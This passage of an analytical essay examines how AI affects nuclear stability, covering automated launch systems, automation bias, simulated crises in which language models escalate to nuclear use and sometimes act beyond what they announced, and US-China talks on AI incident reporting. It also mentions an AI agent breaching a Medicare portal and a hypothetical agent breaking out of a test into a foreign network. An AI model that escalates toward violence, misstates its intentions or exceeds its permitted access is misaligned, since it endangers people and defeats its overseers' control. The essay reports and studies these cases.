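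A country with an ordinary programme would gain most from this improvement, because its chance of setting off a false alarm would fall from one in ten to one in a hundred. That gives it a reason to let rivals see more of its work. But the same access could help rivals steal the model or choose where to attack, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Arnold notes that MAIM's proponents expect AI-assisted verification to help once AI development needs fewer computers or becomes less centralised. He objects that the tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after the point in AI's development when rivals need them most.

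## What AI does to warning, retaliation and advice in a crisis

Sensors and software that help a government watch a rival's data centres could also help it find the rival's nuclear weapons. AI might therefore increase the temptation to strike first even if nobody builds AGI. A government can wait in a crisis as long as it is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and that confidence often depends on submarines and truck-mounted missiles that an attacker can't find.

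### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI could expose both missile trucks and submarines. On land, drones could watch the trucks for long periods, and algorithms could combine the drones' pictures with other intelligence fast enough to follow the trucks almost in real time. At sea, sensors could report submarines passing through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A US Office of Naval Research project aimed to collect ocean data and train AI systems to track targets better than people do.

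An attacker that has found a truck must still hit it before it moves away. Suppose the truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead can destroy it from up to 3 kilometres away. If half an hour passes between the last sighting and the explosion, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, and the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover that area. If the delay is five minutes, a few would be enough. AI can shorten the analysis but not the missile's flight. The attacker would also have to hit every truck in a large country at about the same moment, while the defender tried to hide them.

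Submarines are even harder to monitor, because small underwater drones have limited power and difficulty communicating. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a huge number of sensors. Horowitz thinks it would also require better batteries and smaller electronics, as well as better AI. He accepts that the danger would grow if all these technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

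A government may come to fear AI submarine tracking long before it works. A rival that could follow a navy's submarines would keep this secret, so the navy might never find out and can't easily disprove a rumour that its submarines can be found. In the first payoff table, a government's loss from being struck while it waits is 10. If it comes to believe that AI tracking would raise that loss to 19, its threshold for striking first falls from 57% to 25%, even though no submarine has become easier to find. Overrating one's own tracking is also dangerous, because a government that thinks it could disarm its rival may take risks in a crisis.

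### Why insecure states have more reason to automate

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that the effect of AI on stability depends on how far each state trusts its second strike. A state confident that it could retaliate gains little from an AI system that saves a few minutes but may fail, so it can keep slower procedures run by people. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders at the start of a war has more reason to accept an unreliable system. It might let software judge whether an attack has begun, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vessels that can stay at sea for years.

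Conventional war could add to this pressure. If AI lets armies fight much faster, leaders may fear they will lose before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning, or authorize field commanders in advance to launch. Horowitz notes, however, that nuclear war plans already account for sudden conventional defeat.

He expects highly vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. The US Air Force chose to keep a crew on its new B-21 bomber, but Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, later named Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear weapon. Analysts dispute how close it is to deployment.

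Russia fits the theory poorly because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Horowitz attributes its interest in automation to its conventional weakness, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is a different motive from doubt about its second strike. He also suggests that such states might automate because autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch. Software would leave fewer people between the ruler and the weapons. North Korea is both autocratic and vulnerable, so its behaviour could not show which motive mattered more. Horowitz says the evidence to settle the question does not exist yet.

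Automation can also make it easier for leaders to wait. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if he were dead. But the system might also pass on launch authority when communications had failed and the leadership was still alive.

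If Horowitz is right, convincing China that American AI could find its missiles would make the United States less safe, because China might respond by automating its forces. He proposes an agreement to keep people in control of launch decisions, but his argument implies that the states most tempted to automate would have the least reason to sign. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have made some commitment of this kind, while North Korea and Israel have not.

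Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in nuclear command brought both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they find that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear communications against cyberattack. They also see modest progress toward agreement on human control. The Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

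Horowitz's theory predicts this for a confident state, though competing priorities could also explain it. The risk remains because an AI system with no role in launch orders can still generate a warning to a president that the enemy is preparing to attack.

### Better warning and too much trust

AI could make a crisis safer by improving the warnings that leaders receive. Horowitz argues that if software recognised a missile launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think and less reason to act hastily on a false alarm. Software also doesn't get tired or angry, and armed forces have strong reasons to test it thoroughly because they want their weapons to work and to remain under their control.

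There have been too few nuclear attacks to train an AI warning system on, so developers would have to use simulated ones. The system might then fail when it encountered something the simulations had left out. An enemy or a third party might also hack it or feed it false signals.

The people who are supposed to catch these errors may trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely reliable indicators. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to deadly attacks on friendly forces.

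Automation bias could cancel the benefit of a better warning system. Suppose the old system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and officers like Petrov catch nine out of ten. A false alarm then reaches the leadership on one night in 10,000. A new system raises a false alarm on only one night in 10,000, but the officers trust it so completely that they catch none. The leadership receives as many false alarms as before, and probably has more faith in them. If the officers still caught half, only half as many false alarms would reach the leadership as under the old system.

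Horowitz expects people to overestimate a new technology at first, and he thinks AI most threatens strategic stability during this stage. Disappointment or accidents may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. In one survey, for example, soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. Officers with too little trust in AI might ignore an accurate system that could have exposed a false alarm. Trust should come to match performance with experience, but real nuclear warnings are so rare that officers may get little of it, which makes training especially important. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning.

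Language models may be even easier to overtrust. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that these models appear to deliberate and exercise judgement but only predict likely sequences of symbols. A leader who mistakes this for real judgement may defer to a model on whether to go to war. Erskine and Miller expect AI to contribute directly to such decisions soon, partly because AI companies now seek military work. Scale AI, for instance, has promoted a version of Meta's Llama model to strategic planners.

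### What people did when a rival had AI

In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested whether AI in a rival's forces leads people to escalate. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with a total of 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, whose ally Orange State had a territorial dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. CSIS divided the players at random into two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple had some. The players didn't know that Purple would escalate in each of the three rounds whatever they did.

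In the first round, the two groups did not differ significantly in how forceful their choices were overall. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest signals ten times. The other group chose them four times and more often used moderate moves to probe its rival. The clearest difference came in the third round, after Purple had struck early-warning radars and Green's bomber airfields. Players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks. The groups' estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly.

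The CSIS games give some evidence that not knowing what a rival's AI can do makes conventional escalation worse. They cannot support CSIS's broader conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own". Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games did not compare rivals with and without it, and with 29 players only a large effect was likely to show.

Some players wanted to slow the crisis by attacking the systems that helped Purple's leaders make decisions. CSIS warns that blinding a rival could set off an automatic retaliation system like Perimeter.

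### Language models in simulated crises

The players in those games were people, but researchers have also tested language models as players. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries in a simulation. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

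In *AI GONE AWRY Game*, three members of that group, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, asked people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities to decide how to use a new AI tool during a crisis over Taiwan. This is closer to what a government would face, since a government is more likely to consult a model than to let one decide alone.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put newer models on both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same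 time. Occasionally an accident made a nuclear move more extreme than the model had chosen, and the rival could not tell that it was an accident.

The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels of escalation.

| | Limited nuclear use or beyond | Threat of all-out attack or beyond | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
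| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks happened because an accident escalated a less extreme choice, while Gemini chose its one all-out attack deliberately. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against other models when there was no deadline, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won six of those eight. GPT-5.2 also made a mistake resembling mirror-imaging. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-calibration, while Payne considers it a deliberate strategy.

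### How far the rules explain the results

Much of this escalation may come from the design of the game. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won. Conceding was therefore usually a losing move, and a side could win by being the only one to launch an all-out nuclear attack, which few real governments would call a victory.

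The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the players read that backing down would make allies defect. In another, they read that the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack in this second scenario. Because the instructions there create what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, a first strike is weak evidence that a model lacks restraint.

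Payne points out that the same conditions produced very different behaviour. In the scenario about allies, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. The results are good evidence that the models differ from one another, but they don't show how often the models would use nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded compromise. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario it came with.

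Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, the wording. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version five times by choosing from a fixed list, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but chose threats of nuclear force in 8% to 22%.

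These figures are closer to Payne's than they first appear. The two sides in his games made about 31 decisions per game on average. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include one. The scoring, the scenarios and the rivals' own escalation could help explain the large remaining gap between that and Payne's 95%. The benchmark uses single questions and mostly different models, so it does not replicate Payne's experiment.

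The benchmark also showed that models answer inconsistently, which a single game would not reveal. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore receive opposite advice about threatening nuclear war. Adding sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by at most eight percentage points. The country mattered more, with that share at 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

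Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so their results cannot show whether the models are less restrained than people.

### Whose strategic ideas the models reflect

Payne suggests that the models may treat small nuclear weapons as usable because they were trained on Cold War writing that did so. Their reasoning about escalation also resembled that of the American strategist Herman Kahn, although the prompts mentioned "escalation control", which may have influenced them. If Payne is right, a model might apply American assumptions about nuclear war even when advising the Chinese government.

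The benchmark gives little support to the simpler idea that models adopt the doctrine of their developers' country. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, threatened nuclear force most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, chose nuclear options least often. Models also took some account of the country they were advising. In a small sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its no-first-use promise. But Chinese and American developers may train on many of the same texts, so these results do not rule out a common American influence.

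Changing the language a model reasons in is a more direct test. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This suggests that the writing a model draws on may matter, but it reveals little about Chinese or Russian strategic thought. Another evaluation they cite, based on United Nations Security Council records, found that models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. The benchmark's own questions were all in English.

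It is plausible but unproven that the models are biased toward Western strategic writing. A better test would give the same crisis scenarios to models in English, Chinese and Russian, and to American, Chinese and Russian officers, under rules that allow a concession to end the crisis well. Researchers also need to learn how often a model's advice changes what a leader does.

Zatsepina's warning that decision aids would widen the gap between rival doctrines assumes that each side's aid would reflect that side's doctrine. If both sides' models were trained mostly on the same American books, they might give the same answers and still be wrong about one of the governments. An American president who asked such a model what Beijing was about to do could get an American strategist's guess and mistake it for knowledge of China.

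## Whether talks can give rivals a common conception

An American president can also ask Beijing what it means. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, leads new talks with China on AI. Before the September 2026 summit, he said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Cold War scholars disagree about whether talks ever gave Washington and Moscow such a vision.

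### How rivals might learn

In *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), the American political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished simple learning from complex learning. In simple learning, a government finds better means to the same end. For example, a general staff might discover how easily an enemy could destroy its bombers and switch to sheltered missiles, while still planning to win a nuclear war. In complex learning, a government sees that its aims conflict and changes them. It might conclude that it cannot be safe as long as its rival fears a first strike.

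Nye thought the two superpowers had come to share a good deal of knowledge about how destructive nuclear weapons were and how governments might lose control of them, but much less about which forces a stable deterrent needed. This is roughly what one would expect, since both sides could learn from tests and accidents, but no experiment could settle how many missiles were enough.

Emanuel Adler described how the ideas spread in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control around 1960, and some of them then advised the Kennedy administration. Soviet scientists heard the same arguments from Americans at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs had met since 1957, and later in official negotiations. Adler called the American group an epistemic community, a network of experts who agree on how something works and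 what governments should do about it.

Governments may have listened to these experts only when it suited them. Moscow and Washington each opposed missile defences mainly when the other side was building them, and they signed the ABM Treaty when both had reasons to save money. Adler's account allows for this, because he thought politicians chose which of the experts' ideas to use. The governments' interests probably had more influence than the experts on when they signed agreements, but less on what the agreements contained. A government that suddenly wants to slow an arms race needs a proposal its rival will recognise, and by 1990 Soviet and American officials had been discussing warheads per missile for two decades.

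Something like Adler's network exists for AI. In March 2024, Chinese and Western computer scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That is close to the line MAIM's proponents want states to enforce. Neither government has adopted it, though, and in the nuclear case about thirty years passed before the experts' theory appeared in a joint statement.

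### A hotline without instructions

Governments can open a communication channel much faster than they can agree on what to say through it. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link for written messages, which journalists still call the "red telephone".

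The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft flying toward it were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria. Both messages got through, but the two leaders did not agree about missile defence when they met at Glassboro later that month.

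The 1963 agreement did not say which events required a message, and the two governments took eight years to settle part of that question. In 1971, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. Agreeing on these triggers did not guarantee that a message would be sent. No public record shows that Moscow contacted Washington about the missile warning that Petrov judged to be false in September 1983.

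The Chinese and American defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. China treated talking as a benefit of good relations, as it had in its disputes with Washington over Taiwan.

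The two governments have since tried to improve on this. In September 2026 they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. ABC News quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents. Another incident like the balloon would test whether these contacts achieve that.

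### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death").

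*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a new round of AI talks after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but announced few details. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The summit that followed produced a dialogue and an incident channel. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the September session the countries' first AI dialogue, but they had already held AI talks in Geneva.

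The two governments describe the arrangement in nearly the same words, but the American account, especially Bessent's part of it, contains more:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Direct channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
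| Testing models before release | Expected on the agenda | Not listed |
| Military use | Humans involved in any major military action | AI under human control; no limits on military systems mentioned |

The first row concerns the technology's name, and the two governments published different accounts of what they had agreed even about that. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while China's foreign ministry went on calling it AI. The practical danger is small as long as everyone knows that "SI" means AI in general. It would be larger if an officer received an urgent message about an "SI incident" and knew the term only from the debate about machines that outthink people.

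China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that China was willing to keep communicating through the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) ("China to keep communicating with the US through the intergovernmental AI dialogue"). He called this part of building the "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that both presidents have endorsed. Tying AI to that phrase is encouraging, but it also makes the dialogue a benefit of good relations that China could withhold, as it refused the telephone call in 2023.

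In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more modest aim for the talks than the shared vision he had mentioned in September. Lianhe Zaobao's *贝森特：美中在AI合作与竞争中须清醒认识彼此分歧* ("Bessent: the US and China must be clear-eyed about their differences in AI cooperation and competition") reports that he wanted the talks to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and that he said nobody should have illusions about their differences. This aim is closer to what the hotline did.

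The governments had promised another exchange by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue takes the stage") said that He and Bessent had chaired the September session and gave the date of the next one as 27 November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced the next day that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

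### The promise about military AI

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement.

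The new promise covers much more than the 2024 one, which applied only to nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. A decision to use a nuclear weapon is easy to recognize. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or must confirm every strike.

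Suppose an AI system picks 200 targets and an officer has ten minutes to approve them, which leaves three seconds for each. One government could call that human control, while the other could call it an autonomous attack that a human merely signed off on. A presidential promise of human control that allows both interpretations does not give their armed forces a common rule.

### What counts as an incident

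The incident channel has the same difficulty. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) finds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents a government must report, or what either side should do after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

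Even expert analysts suggest different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal had happened in China, Washington would have had to report it under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's, because the agent reached only aggregated statistics.

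A low threshold produces so many reports that officials may stop reading them. With a high threshold, the victim of a harmless intrusion gets no explanation and has to guess, even if the intrusion was in a missile laboratory. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, proposes quickly telling the two leaders about incidents that affect nuclear command systems, which suggests sorting incidents by location as well as damage.

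Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank attached to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed common terms for AI risks and graded responses instead of red lines. Such a scale might require written notice within a week for an AI agent that strays into a commercial website, a call within a day for one found in a government network, and a call between leaders within an hour for one that threatens a power grid. With a red line, a government that misjudges an event either does nothing or attacks, whereas an error of one grade on the scale would lead it, for example, to call when written notice would have been enough.

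The American and Soviet navies did something similar in 1972, when they agreed on rules and signals for ships and aircraft operating close to each other. They did not need a common theory of deterrence to do so. But the agreement did not limit how many ships either side built, and graded responses leave a similar gap. Supporters of MAIM would object that a country could move toward superintelligence without ever triggering more than the mildest response. Graded responses suit accidents, but it is much less clear that they could stop a deliberate bid for dominance.

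### The sceptics' case

Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA reports that he still saw some value in dialogue as a way to understand the risks and build confidence. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose limits on AI altogether, would expect China to sign whatever constrained the Americans and ignore the rest.

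China's past behaviour supports part of this case. It used the Geneva talks to complain about export controls, and it has suspended military and nuclear talks over Taiwan. A sceptic could add that every meeting gives Chinese officials a chance to learn which dangers worry American laboratories most.

Some supporters of the talks make the same point about China. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, argues that the talks let the United States see where Chinese AI is going and what its weaknesses are. Without them, she asked at a public event, how would Americans understand those weaknesses, "much less how to exploit it?" Chinese officials can read this too. In 1958 Kuznetsov said that Western inspectors would really be collecting military information, and an argument like Chu's would have supported his claim.

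The sceptics are probably right that talks will not produce a treaty soon. Even Chan, who favours the dialogue, calls an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Their case against a channel for reporting incidents is weaker, because a government gains nothing from retaliating against an accident, whether or not it trusts its rival. But reporting an accident also reveals information to the rival. If the United States told China that an agent had broken out of a test and into a Chinese network, China would learn roughly what the model could do and how badly its owner had contained it.

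### Why AGI resists arms control

Jane Vaynman's work with Andrew Coe explains why inspections can expose military secrets. In an essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear technology needs special facilities that outsiders can observe and that have few other uses. But to be sure that a data centre was doing no military work, an inspector would have to see nearly everything in it, including the company's trade secrets.

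Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognisable rather than limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that required military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. The cartel would be selective, so it would not have to wait for a universal treaty. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including higher prices from governments, access to markets otherwise closed to them, and public help with the cost of complying.

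Recognisable military systems would help prevent some misreadings that could start a war. If an ordinary company's AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese network, investigators could check whether it carried a military mark. But a missing mark would prove little, because a government planning a covert attack would leave it off. The cartel would have to make unmarked military systems hard to build or penalise governments caught with them, which would require much of the inspection that the proposal was meant to avoid.

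The plan also does little about the fear behind MAIM. A Chinese official who fears an American superintelligence is worried about a training run at a private company, which would count as civilian until somebody used the result. Katzke and Futerman's treaty on the largest data centres addresses that fear more directly, for as long as training needs them.

### What a working channel would need

A victim would learn something from a report, but it would also learn something from silence. Suppose a government finds a foreign AI agent in a power company's network and thinks that an accident and an attack are equally likely. Assume also that rivals report 90% of their accidents before the victim finds them, and disguise 10% of their attacks as reported accidents. Out of 200 intrusions, half of them accidents, the victim would see this:

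| | Reported first | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accidents | 90 | 10 |
| 100 attacks | 10 | 90 |

A report cuts the chance that an incident was an attack from 50% to 10%, but if no report comes, the chance rises to 90%. A channel that usually works therefore makes the accidents it misses more dangerous than they would be without it. If rivals reported only 20% of accidents in time, a report would cut the chance only to 33% and silence would raise it only to 53%, so the channel would matter much less.

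Companies' duty to report matters because a government cannot warn its rival about an accident that its own companies have not reported. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited four weeks after recording the breach to report it. Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to share those reports. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. That may be fast enough for regulators, but a rival that has just found an intruder in its power grid will not wait that long for an explanation.

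The agreed triggers would have to be concrete enough for a duty officer to apply without legal advice. The 1971 agreement offers a partial model, since an officer can recognise an unidentified object on a radar screen. Another workable trigger would be "an agent entered a government network in the other country without permission". "A serious incident" would be too vague, because the officer would have to guess how the other side would see it.

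Each government would also need designated contacts who can reach the staff monitoring its warning systems. Norway notified Russia and other countries before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Triolo thinks the AI channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions.

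Bessent and He currently lead the AI talks as well as the trade talks, and UDN reports that the two sides were preparing the November session within the trade talks. This arrangement makes sense because the two men meet often and their presidents listen to them. But they also bargain over tariffs, minerals and chips, and either could be tempted to offer or withhold an AI meeting to gain something else.

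The temptation to tie the talks to chip export controls is growing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September proposal left those controls out, which was a sensible start. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States then restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, and China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

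Washington and Moscow kept their hotline running through the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. The American and Chinese governments could likewise separate the incident channel from the wider dialogue by giving it its own staff and promising in writing to keep it open whatever happened to the talks on trade or Taiwan. China might still refuse to answer, as it did over the balloon. But a government that had made this promise would find it harder to describe its silence as a normal protest, and its rival would have to take the silence more seriously.
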